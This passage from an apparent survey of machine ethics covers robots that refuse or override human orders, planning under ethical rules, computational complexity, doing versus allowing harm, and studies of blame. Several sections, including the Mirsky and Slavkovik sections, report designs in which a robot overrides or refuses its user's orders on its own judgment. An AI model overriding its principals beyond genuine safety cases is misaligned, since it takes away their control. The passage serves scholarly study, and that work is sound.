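Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Nao humanoid standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, the robot detected the drop with its sonar and replied that there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, which created an exception to the safety rule, and the robot obeyed the next order to walk. This was a proof of concept, and Briggs and Scheutz planned more systematic tests. Briggs, Williams and colleagues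 (2021) later argue that the wording of a refusal matters as well as the decision to refuse.

None of this would make the care robot help the person in the hall. The reasoning begins when somebody speaks to the robot, and the person walking towards the puddle has said nothing. Both obligations that Briggs and Scheutz formalise also depend on what someone in authority wants. An engineer could add an obligation to protect residents whether or not they ask, but something other than an order would still have to trigger the robot's reasoning.

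*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) comes closer by considering the plan behind an order. A guide robot's handler may ask for a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing they can't safely use. In Mirsky's model, developed with Peter Stone, the robot combines a standing objective, such as keeping the handler safe, with the immediate order. It infers the handler's plan, checks it against both, and proposes another route if it finds a conflict. It may also ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the order. The robot looks ahead and comes up with the new route itself, but it is still responding to a request. A standing objective could also justify acting without a request, as when a guide dog pulls its handler clear of an obstacle.

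When a robot refuses a request, somebody has time to object. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose that a robot check whether a request is feasible, safe, acceptable under its norms and efficient, and justify any refusal. To save time, it would run these checks only when something about the request gave it a reason to. The user could accept liability and override a refusal made on legal or ethical grounds, unless the refusal protects other people. Slavkovik and colleagues are less consistent about danger to the user. They would let users accept risks to themselves, yet they say the owner of a robot guide dog should not be able to order it into the path of a car.

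In one of their examples, a nurse robot must both refuse a request and help someone else. A patient asks it for water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, and that patient's own robot is too far away. Refusing to fetch the water frees the nurse robot to help, but it also needs a reason to go to the second patient. Slavkovik and colleagues provide that reason by ranking the robot's responsibilities, so that it turns down a request when something more important needs doing.

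The ranking can also give a robot a reason to do nothing. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot refuses to mop up a spill because a second robot is due to clean that floor later. This is efficient if the hall is empty. But if somebody is already walking towards the spill, the robot would have to notice them and recognise that the second robot will come too late.

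## Planning whole courses of action under ethical rules

A robot can keep to its rules at every step and still reach an ethical dead end, where every remaining action breaks a rule. Suppose the care robot has to take medicine to a resident at the other end of the building. The long route goes through the lounge and takes 3 minutes. The short route goes down a narrow corridor and takes 2 minutes, but there is a 0.2 chance that staff will park a bed behind the robot while a frail resident is coming the other way. The robot's only options would then be to squeeze past the resident, reverse into a bedroom whose occupant has asked for privacy, or stay put and block a fire exit, all of which its rules forbid.

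A step-by-step check allows the short route because turning into the corridor and moving along it break no rule until the bed arrives. After that, the check can only block proposed actions, and even stopping, the usual fallback, breaks a rule. A consequence engine would make the same mistake if its simulation of each action ended before the bed appeared. A planner that forbids any risk of a dead end takes the long route and delivers the medicine one minute later.

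A planner could instead treat the dead end as a cost and add it to the travel time. If being trapped counts as *c* minutes, the expected cost of the short route is 2 + 0.2*c*, and the planner prefers the long route only if:

2 + 0.2*c* > 3, or *c* > 5

A designer who sets *c* at 4 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the robot should take the corridor every time and break a rule on one trip in five. Researchers have tried to make such decisions explicit by judging plans after a planner has produced them, building the rules into the search for a plan, and supervising software that has already learned how to act.

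### Judging a finished plan

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) worked out how to judge a whole plan under six moral principles. They argue that judging each action in isolation can give the wrong answer. Waking a resident to give her medicine briefly makes her worse off, so a utilitarian check of that action alone would forbid it, even if she is much better off by the end of the plan.

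Their model consists of facts about the world, actions that change the facts, events that happen at fixed times, and a goal. The designer gives every action and every fact a moral value *u*, which is negative if it is bad. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. For a plan with actions *a*₀ to *a*ₙ₋₁ that ends in state *s*ₙ, the two simplest principles are:

deontological: *u*(*aᵢ*) ≥ 0 for every action in the plan

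utilitarian: *u*(*s*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*s′*) for every state *s′* that the robot could have reached

The do-no-harm principle depends on what caused the harm. A plan passes if every bad fact in the final state would still be true whichever action or combination of actions we left out of the robot's plan. For example, a robot turns on a bright light and a loud radio, and a sleeping resident wakes up. If either one alone would have woken her, we have to leave out both to see that the robot caused her to wake.

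A variant, do-no-instrumental-harm, permits harm as a side effect but not as a means to the robot's goal. The doctrine of double effect also requires that no action be bad in itself, that the goal include something good and nothing bad, and that the final state have a positive value overall. The sixth principle, which Lindner and colleagues call Asimovian, also covers inaction, permitting harm only if no plan could have prevented it.

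They applied the principles to two well-known dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted |
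| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The Asimovian principle also forbids doing nothing, so the bystander is in an ethical dead end from the start. This is because the principle applies to each harm separately. One plan would save the five and another would save the one, so it is unacceptable to let either the five or the one die, even though no plan saves everybody. The do-no-harm principle always permits doing nothing, but a robot that is also responsible for the harm it allows has no guaranteed permissible option.

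These dilemmas test whether the definitions match familiar moral judgments, but they leave out much of the corridor problem. The model has no probabilities, so a designer would have to assume either that the bed arrives or that it doesn't. Under the principles, only harm that remains at the end counts. If the robot blocked the fire exit for five minutes and then moved on, the harm would not affect the verdict unless the designer had added a permanent fact such as "the exit was blocked at some point".

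In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) use linear temporal logic to describe the whole course of a plan. A rule in this logic can require that something is always true or that it eventually becomes true, so "never block the fire exit" applies throughout a journey, not just at the end. They also rank values, and a lower-ranked value matters only if the plans tie on the higher ones.

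When a plan fails an ethical check, people need to know why. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes a three-action plan in which the second and third actions are bad. The software can explain why the deontological principle forbids the plan by naming either bad action, but an engineer who removed only that action would still have a forbidden plan. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) develops the same approach to explain why a robot rejected a particular alternative.

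Checking finished plans also doesn't produce a better one. A planner that looks only for the fastest route could keep proposing similar routes through the corridor. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) therefore evaluated several ways of generating plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, had earlier ranked plans instead of passing or failing them. Their software agent, ETHAN, uses ethical reasoning as a fallback. An ethical policy ranks the agent's principles by importance, and the agent compares the available plans by the principles they would break. According to the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), the agent chooses the least unethical plan, and model checking establishes that the agent respects the ranking of principles.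 The test case was an uncrewed aircraft that had the rules of the air built in but had to put human life first, even when that meant breaking those rules. This line of work also includes the proofs about emergency landing sites.

If a designer ranked avoiding injury first, keeping fire exits clear second and privacy third, the robot in the blocked corridor would back into the bedroom. ETHAN's method is useful when every option is bad, because it can choose among them where a plain check would reject them all. It would keep the robot out of the corridor only if somebody had labelled the short route as a possible breach of privacy. But with that label and no probabilities, the robot would avoid the corridor even if the chance of meeting a bed were one in a million.

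Lindner and colleagues argue that this ranking is consequentialist, although it resembles a list of duties, because it orders plans by their final results. They also point out that it does not distinguish between causing harm and using harm as a means.

### Building the rules into the search

A planner can avoid the corridor without any label if it applies the rules during its search. The usual tool is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and actions, the probability of every result and a reward for each step. Its solution is a policy, which covers trips whether or not the bed arrives. A constrained version adds separate cost functions for the rules. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that face moral choices in sequence, defines the constrained problem this way.

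Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, criticise ethical governors as "myopic" because they consider only the system's immediate reaction. Their own method keeps the task and the ethics in separate modules. The planner looks for the policy π with the highest task value *V* among those that satisfy a moral principle ρ:

maximise *V*^π subject to ρ(π)

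For the simplest principle, the designer lists forbidden states, and the policy may never choose an action with any chance of reaching one. The planner keeps track of μ(*s*, *a*), the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, with later occasions counting for less by a discount factor γ. The total for each state has to match the traffic coming into it:

sum over *a* of μ(*s′*, *a*) = *d*(*s′*) + γ × sum over *s* and *a* of *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) μ(*s*, *a*)

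Here *d*(*s′*) is the probability of starting in *s′*, and *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. The moral rule sets μ(*s*, *a*) to zero for every action that might lead to a forbidden state.

In the corridor example, every action in the trapped state leads to a forbidden state, so all the μ values there must be zero. If we treat the journey down the corridor as one step, the traffic into the trapped state is 0.2γ × μ(fork, short route). This must also be zero, so the robot can never take the short route. The designer only has to list the forbidden states, because the equations also rule out the short route at the fork, where the robot still has a choice.

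Obeying the rules costs the robot time, and Svegliato and colleagues call the loss the *price of morality*. It is the largest gap, over all possible states, between the value of the best policy without the rules and the best policy with them:

ψ = max over *s* of |*V*^moral(*s*) − *V*^amoral(*s*)|

Measured from the fork, the delay is one minute, or 50% of a two-minute trip, assuming that being trapped itself takes no time. A designer who thinks this delay is too long can change the rules openly.

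They measured how much following ethical rules reduced performance in simulations of a self-driving car in a city with streets, county roads and highways. On each road, the car met light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It could drive at the speed limit, or 10 miles per hour above or below it. The researchers based three sets of rules on simplified versions of moral theories. Divine command theory became a list of forbidden states. Prima facie duties, which can conflict, became penalties with a limit on their total. Virtue ethics became a requirement to act as a good driver had acted in the same situation.

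| Rules | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also never drive at the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties with a tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties with a tolerance of 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties with a tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Copy a cautious driver | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
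| Copy cautious and "proactive" drivers | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The second and sixth rows are identical although they represent different moral theories. The cautious driver keeps to the speed limit in light traffic and slows down in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest driving that the rules in the second row permit. In these simulations, the content of the rules mattered more than the theory behind them.

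The sharp rise in price in the last row is harder to explain. Under the paper's definition, an action is acceptable if it appears in any of the good driver's journeys, so adding journeys can only give the car more freedom. The car probably had to copy journeys that were both cautious and proactive, a narrower set than the paper's notation suggests. "Proactive" here means avoiding highways and crowded places such as the college. The car has to look ahead to do this, but it starts nothing except its own trip.

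A tolerance can also produce odd behaviour. If the dead end carries a penalty of 10, the short route has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2. With a tolerance of 1 and no discounting, the best policy takes the corridor on a random half of all trips and averages 2.5 minutes. Similarly, the simulated car sometimes drove above the limit on its first road when its tolerance was 9. Limiting the average penalty is a reasonable way to control a small risk across many trips, but it is not a good justification to offer a resident whose privacy the robot invaded because of a random choice.

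Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to program a car that broke a speed rule at most once per trip on average and never drove fast in heavy traffic. Each expert tried it once by changing the car's rewards and once by defining duties with a tolerance. With the duties, every expert produced the best possible policy, in 24 minutes on average. Changing the rewards took 45 minutes on average, and most of the resulting policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. The study was small, and the task favoured the new method because a tolerance can directly express "at most once on average". Still, the results show that even specialists find it difficult to get a moral requirement right by adjusting numbers like *c*.

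Sometimes no policy satisfies the rules. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise developers to reconsider its moral implications. It is much better to discover this during design than when the robot is already in the corridor. But if a rule demands zero probability of harm, a realistic model will often have no solution, since almost any movement near people carries some tiny risk. The opposite error is to leave the risk out of the model. If the model omits the beds, the planner will choose the short route and prove it safe under that model. Svegliato and colleagues stress that compliance is only as good as the model, and they want developers to document what the rules leave out, such as wildlife on a road.

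Since the rules apply to states, this method can also give a robot ethical initiative. If "person on the floor" is a forbidden state, fetching the cup while someone walks towards the puddle is as unacceptable as knocking them over, and the planner has to find a plan that prevents the fall. An absolute ban would make the problem unsolvable because people sometimes fall whatever a robot does, so the designer would need to penalise the state instead of forbidding it.

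*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) separates moral goals from moral constraints for a similar reason. Reaching someone in danger takes a sequence of actions, so the design treats it as a goal that the agent learns to achieve. While the goal is binding, the only action that counts as fulfilling it in each state is the one chosen by the policy trained for that goal. A constraint such as keeping out of bedrooms doesn't require a particular sequence, and the design handles it with methods for safe learning.

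### Supervising a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Retraining it whenever the rules change would be slow, so Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a normative supervisor, a module that works alongside a trained agent. The supervisor records what happens and checks the agent's moves against a separate list of norms. The agent continues to use its learned behaviour within those limits.

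The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions that allows exceptions. A care robot might have the norm "do not enter a closed bedroom", with an exception that requires it to enter if there is smoke. When there is smoke, the exception overrides the general rule, whereas in ordinary logic the two rules would contradict each other. An engineer can also add or remove norms without retraining the agent.

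Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on variations of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man collects pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, he can eat the ghosts for extra points. In the "vegan" version, a norm forbids eating ghosts, although the agent has learned that doing so earns points. Violations are obvious, but as with the rescue grid, the program has the exact position of everything, so the game does not test perception.

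One aim of Neufeld and colleagues' approach is to handle situations in which full compliance is impossible. If Pac-Man is in a narrow passage with an edible ghost closing in from each side, a supervisor that only removed forbidden moves would leave him with none, so it has to allow the least bad move. ETHAN's ranking does the same in the corridor. But the supervisor had allowed Pac-Man to enter the passage because entering it broke no norm, and his learned preferences gave him no reason to stay out.

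In a later variant, the supervisor punishes violations during training instead of restricting the agent's moves, so the agent can learn which passages tend to lead to violations. The agent learns about compliance and its original goal as separate objectives. The researchers report that the punishments work whatever their size, which removes the difficulty with the number *c*. If compliance comes first, a penalty of 1 for being trapped is as effective as a penalty of 1,000, and the robot takes the long route in both cases.

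Ranking several norms in strict order has the same drawback as in the 2019 ethical layer, where a negligible gain on the top rule outweighs everything below it. In 2026, the group relaxed the strict ordering and reported better overall performance in Pac-Man.

### Uncertain outcomes and rival moral theories

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues considered whether Hal should take his neighbour's insulin. The paper starts from the problem that moral theories don't all measure the same thing. Applying utilitarianism requires numbers for good and bad outcomes, whereas applying a theory of duties requires knowing which duties an action breaks. Their planner assesses the possible outcomes under each theory in that theory's own terms, then compares policies using hypothetical retrospection, a method from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

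The method considers how a decision would look afterwards, given what the decision-maker knew at the time. In one example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. The company could later be criticised for making the beauty product, because it gave up the chance to save lives, but not for researching the drug and failing, because it accepted a reasonable risk. The planner turns each possible outcome into an argument, which attacks a choice if, looking back from that outcome, another choice would have been better.

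The worst outcome of the short route is that the care robot gets trapped. If that happened, a duty-based argument would be that the robot knew of the risk and could have avoided it by taking one minute longer. A utilitarian could object that the long route wastes that minute, but the objection is weak if the resident's medicine wasn't urgent. It would be stronger if she needed the medicine within two and a half minutes, or if the chance of meeting a bed were one in a million.

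Unlike a fixed ban, retrospection allows the robot to accept a small risk for a good reason. It also gives the worst outcome more weight than an average does, because someone has to be able to defend the decision even if that outcome happens. But retrospection doesn't settle how much risk was reasonable. In the corridor, one person could defend the short route at a chance of 0.02 while another rejected it, and the designer would still have to choose whose judgment the robot follows.

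### Scoring a whole trajectory

*Mechanical Conscience* applies a running score to everything a system does. Each norm has a function φ that is negative when the system violates the norm, and more negative the worse the violation. The deviation Ψ adds up the violations, each weighted by its importance α. "Mechanical guilt", *G*, is the total over time:

Ψ = sum over *i* of αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

*G* = sum over *t* of γᵗ Ψₜ

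A filter sits between the controller and the motors. It replaces the controller's action *u*₀ with the action *u* that minimises:

(*u* − *u*₀)² + ηΨ(*u*)

The first term keeps the correction small, and η sets how much the violation matters. The paper describes the filter as correcting an action as much as necessary to make it acceptable, but this is true only if η is large enough. Suppose the controller proposes a speed of 1.0 metres per second past a resident and the limit is 0.4. With α = 1, the filter sets the speed to 1 − η/2, but never below 0.4. If η is 0.6, the robot passes at 0.7 metres per second, and it obeys the limit only if η is at least 1.2.

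The filter also wouldn't keep the robot out of the corridor. At the fork, neither route violates a norm, so Ψ is zero and the filter changes nothing. Guilt starts to rise only once the robot is trapped. The paper also defines a version that looks ahead by maximising expected reward minus β times the expected deviation over a chosen number of steps. That version could avoid the corridor, but only if β were above some threshold, as with *c*.

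The discount γ is also a problem because it gives later violations less weight. If γ is 0.9, a violation ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A violation at the hundredth step would add less than a ten-thousandth as much to the running total as the same violation at the start, so an auditor relying on the total would hardly notice it. Setting γ to 1, which the framework permits, avoids this.

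The main experiment put four simulated agents in a shared space, each heading for its own destination, for 200 episodes. Without a filter, they came too close to one another in 18.7% of time steps. A filter that applied norms to each agent separately reduced this only to 17.9%. Adding a norm about the distance between agents reduced it to 3.1%, and a further norm against deadlock to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. The results show that individually acceptable actions can together have an unacceptable result, as in the corridor. But the four conditions differed in their norms, not in how far ahead the filter looked, so the improvement came from adding the missing norm, and the experiment tells us little about the value of judging whole trajectories.

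### What it costs to check

Some moral principles take far more computation to check than others. Lindner and colleagues proved how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a finished plan satisfies each principle they studied.

| Principle | What the check may have to examine | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Each action once | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | Every combination of actions to leave out | co-NP-complete |
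| Do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect | Every combination of effects to leave out | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | Every state that any plan could reach | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | Every plan that might have prevented a harm | PSPACE-complete |

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains complexity classes with a salad bar. If you judge each ingredient separately, the work grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. To find the best combination of 30 ingredients, you would have to choose among 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and tasting one per second would take about 34 years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

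Like the search for the best combination, the do-no-harm check can require testing every subset of a plan's actions. A plan with 30 actions has about a billion subsets, and a computer that tested a million per second would need roughly 18 minutes to go through them. With 40 actions, it would need nearly 13 days. No known method for a co-NP-complete problem avoids this kind of growth in every case, but a single counterexample is easy to confirm. If somebody points out that the resident would have slept on without the light and the radio, one more simulation is enough to check.

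PSPACE-complete problems need only a reasonable amount of memory, but they are at least as hard as co-NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe they are harder. Even a single counterexample may be an enormously long plan. This matters for proactive machine ethics because the Asimovian principle also forbids allowing harm through inaction. A robot that must only avoid causing harm can limit its check to parts of its own plan, but one that must also prevent harm has to consider everything it could have done instead. The ethical layers with thirty destinations or five tasks stayed fast because they only checked whether anything on a short list would be better.

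Stenseke finds similar obstacles in nearly every ethical problem he analyses, including those involving rules, uncertainty, other people's strategies and learning. He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", meaning that no machine can satisfy a moral theory perfectly in every case. His results also describe the worst case, so a care robot with ten possible actions and a dozen relevant facts may still finish its checks in an instant. In practice, he concludes, designers have to settle for a decision that is good enough and arrives in time, rather than the best possible one.

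Simple rules take little computation because the robot can apply them without considering alternatives. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) distinguishes *local* evaluation, which is based only on the choice the agent made, from *global* evaluation, which compares that choice with what else the agent could have done. The software can run a local check while it is still working out the consequences of a decision, but a global check needs an extra layer that represents all the situations being compared.

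People have already done much of the work that a local check leaves out. In the footbridge dilemma, the deontological check is quick because Lindner and colleagues had assigned pushing a value of −1. People arrived at the ban on pushing through long experience and argument about what happens when such acts are allowed. A care home's privacy policy also reflects earlier human work, so the robot does not have to determine how residents would feel about a machine in their bedroom.

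With a constrained decision process, the planner computes a policy in advance, and the robot then only has to look up the action for its current state. Svegliato and colleagues calculate that checking a policy against a list of forbidden states takes at most 2 × states × actions × forbidden states operations. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 forbidden states, this is a million operations, which is trivial for a computer. But the number of states grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a building give 1,048,576 states. A learned policy also requires long computation before use, during training.

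An engineer could use a plan based on the bed schedule to give the care robot a rule such as "don't use the east corridor before nine in the morning". The robot could then avoid the dead end with a check as simple as the one Arkin's governor performs. If staff began moving beds in the afternoon, however, the rule would no longer protect anyone, and the robot would have no way to detect the change unless something made it plan again.

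## Whether a robot should intervene unasked

Engineers can already build a robot that predicts an accident, works out how to prevent it and interrupts its errand to do so, at least in a laboratory. The simplest argument for letting the care robot do this unasked is that the person in the hall is hurt just as badly if the robot carries on to the kitchen as if it had knocked them over.

Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher who developed GenEth with Michael Anderson, argues more broadly in *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* that ethical behaviour includes doing things "to bring about ideal states of affairs" as well as refraining from wrong. A robot that only had to avoid wrongdoing could meet its obligations by doing nothing. Anderson thinks work on machine behaviour has concentrated on refraining, which often limits more than necessary what machines can do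 and where people can use them.

Anderson would let machines act autonomously only where ethicists agree about what is acceptable. They would probably agree about a frail person who hasn't seen the water, but not about a resident who is refusing treatment, the subject on which GenEth's panel was most divided. So her argument supports robots taking the initiative in some situations, but doesn't give them general permission to improve people's lives.

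### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think causing a fall is worse than failing to prevent one. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the article that introduced the runaway trolley example, Philippa Foot argued that negative duties, which forbid us to harm people, are generally stricter than positive duties, which require us to help them.

In one of her examples, a hospital has enough of a scarce drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. The hospital should save the five, because it has the same duty to help all six patients and can help more of them. In another, the hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a patient who can't be moved. The hospital must not make the gas, because it could save the five only by killing someone.

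Foot's distinction doesn't excuse the robot that keeps fetching the cup. A positive duty still applies when no stricter duty conflicts with it, and delivering the cup late harms nobody. The distinction matters more for how the robot helps. Calling out is unlikely to hurt anyone, but rolling into a frail person's path may cause the fall the robot was trying to prevent, so on Foot's view it needs a much stronger reason to do this.

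It also matters where the water came from. If it leaked from the robot's own tank, the robot started the events that lead to the fall, and letting the person walk on is no longer merely allowing harm. The ethical layers that compare predicted distances from danger can't make this distinction, because they would score the puddle the same whether or not the robot had made it.

James Rachels argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Another man intends to do the same, but finds that the child has slipped and is already drowning, and just watches. The second man seems no better than the first. Defenders of the distinction can reply that the men's wickedness makes any difference between their acts hard to see. A robot has no such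 motives, but its manufacturer may. A company that could cheaply add a warning, and leaves it out only to avoid liability, can't defend itself just by saying that its robot did nothing.

### Whose duty is it to help?

Positive duties depend on a person's role. English and American law generally doesn't require a stranger to rescue anyone, but it does require more of a lifeguard or a carer. France and Germany can punish even a bystander who fails to give help they could easily give in an emergency. The care robot's job is more like the carer's than the stranger's, but this doesn't show that the robot itself owes anybody help.

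Someone who owes a duty has to answer for failing in it, and nobody can hold a robot to account. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) write in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that robots are "simply tools of various kinds" and that people are always responsible for making sure they behave well. If so, Asimov's clause about inaction puts the duty on the wrong party. A care home owes its residents help, and a robot is one way of providing it, like a smoke alarm or a handrail. The home doesn't fail its residents merely because a robot vacuum cleaner didn't respond to someone's fall.

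But buying a robot can change what the home has to do. Suppose the managers remove one of two night carers because the robot now patrols the hall. If the robot then passes a person who is about to slip and doesn't help, the residents are worse off than before it arrived. The home has taken away a protection they relied on, which is closer to doing harm than to allowing it. So even someone who thinks strangers have no duty to rescue could insist that a robot replacing a carer should help unasked.

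The robot's makers and owners also have to carry out much of this duty in advance by deciding which dangers it should look for and what it may do about them, and they are accountable for what they leave out.

### How people judge a robot that does nothing

In 2015, the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues compared people's moral judgments of robots and humans in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in a coal mine, where a train without brakes was about to hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. The repairman or robot could switch the train to a side rail, where it would kill one miner. Participants said whether switching was morally permissible, then learned the decision and rated how much blame the repairman or robot deserved.

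Participants blamed the robot more than the human for failing to make the sacrifice. They also seemed more willing to permit the robot to make it, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed the first experiment and found that 73.5% had called switching permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

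Komatsu and colleagues then ran a closely matched experiment in Japan and a second one in Japan and the United States. In the second, the only way to save the four miners was to open a chute, through which another miner would fall to his death. The table gives average blame on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible".

| Experiment | Human intervenes | Robot intervenes | Human does nothing | Robot does nothing |
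|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, 464 people in Japan | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Chute, 1,134 people in Japan and the US | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In both experiments, people blamed humans and robots about equally for intervening, but blamed robots 8 or 9 points more than humans for doing nothing. These gaps are modest, about a third of a standard deviation. In the second experiment, the American sample alone didn't show a significant gap. Among participants who had called intervention permissible and then read that the robot or human did nothing, the gap was about 17 points in both countries. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu did not find this pattern, although its methods differed in several ways.

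In both of the later experiments in the table, robots received more blame for acting than for not acting, so a designer who only wanted to minimise blame would program the robot to leave the switch alone. This qualifies a common summary of the research, found in Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, which describes earlier findings as showing that people blame robots more for inaction. The results better support the conclusion that people excuse inaction more readily in a human than in a robot. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that we can easily imagine why a person would hesitate to kill someone, but find it harder to imagine this for a robot.

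The averages also leave out people who refused to treat the robot as something they could judge. Among participants who read about a robot in the second experiment, 25.1% of the Americans and 18.7% of the Japanese refused.

The robot's appearance also affects people's judgments. When Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the mine story, they found the difference between robots and humans only when the robot looked mechanical, not when it looked humanoid. In other experiments, their laboratory eliminated the difference by emphasising the victims' plight. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that participants approved most of creepy-looking robots when these did nothing. If these results hold up, changing only a robot's appearance could change how people judge the same decision.

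Other research makes it even harder to say what the public wants. Across three studies in *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. *Innocence over utilitarianism* covers eight experiments with 3,752 people in which a robot had to rescue someone. People judged the robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident, so they don't simply want robots to save as many lives as possible. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people dislike machines making moral decisions at all, whether in driving, law, medicine or war. Someone could object to a robot having the choice and also blame it for doing nothing, without contradicting themselves.

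None of this research tests a case like the spill in the hall. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* points out that in nearly all the dilemmas studied, acting means sacrificing someone and refusing means doing nothing. People tend to judge harm caused by action more harshly than similar harm caused by inaction, so the results mix reactions to the sacrifice with reactions to acting at all. The care robot can call out without sacrificing anyone, and a useful study would measure how much people blame it for staying silent.

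A robot that calls out also leaves the final choice to the person. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) consider a robot that advises a human coworker in the trolley dilemma. It might recommend doing nothing, because people would blame the coworker less, or recommend acting, because people expect that of robots. The designer has to decide whose blame the advice should minimise. Asking a language model would not settle this neutrally, since Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that such models consistently favour inaction in moral dilemmas.

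### The resident who wants to smoke

A robot can correctly predict harm and still be wrong to intervene. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a resident who smokes at home. Smoking is harmful, but society generally lets adults smoke in their own homes, while spending a good deal on making sure they know the risks. A robot that took the cigarettes away would be treating a competent adult like a child.

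Dennis and Fisher reply that the robot should first ask what the person wants and how strongly they want it, and only then decide whether intervening would be ethical.

John Stuart Mill described a similar limit in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him and turn him back. This doesn't really infringe his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought we should warn him and let him decide whether crossing is worth the risk.

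The person in the hall, who presumably wants to reach the other end without falling, is like the man at the bridge. The robot has only a few seconds to act before the person reaches the puddle, but it can easily guess their wishes. The smoker already knows about the danger and accepts it, and because smoking does its damage over years, the robot has plenty of time to talk to them. A resident who climbs onto a wobbly chair to change a light bulb is a harder case, because the danger is immediate and the resident has probably noticed the wobble and decided to risk it. The robot could offer to hold the chair or fetch a carer, but grabbing the resident would be disrespectful and dangerous.

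Asking the resident won't always settle the matter. A resident with dementia may say "yes, I know" without understanding the risk. Winfield's small robot, which let its proxy walk on after hearing "ok, understood", would have accepted that answer. The robot also shouldn't ask the smoker every morning, so it has to remember the answer, and the home has to decide how long the answer remains valid and who can see it. If the resident next door uses oxygen, the cigarette endangers someone who never agreed to the risk, and the smoker's consent no longer settles whether the robot should act. Dennis and Fisher's reply works well for competent adults who risk only their own health, but the charge of paternalism is also strongest when the robot intervenes with them.

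### When most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if danger is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the care robot's encounters with people is dangerous, in the sense that the person will fall unless something stops them. The robot detects 99% of these dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe encounters. The proportion of alarms that are warranted is:

P(danger | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

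Of 100,000 encounters, 100 are dangerous, and the robot detects 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 safe encounters. If it intervenes at every alarm, only 99 of its 1,098 interventions, or about 9%, are warranted.

Whether intervening unasked is acceptable depends on how the robot intervenes. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a spoken warning prevents 60% of the falls the robot detects and that stepping in the way prevents 90%. Suppose also that stepping in the way startles or trips people, causing a fall in 2% of the encounters that would otherwise have been safe.

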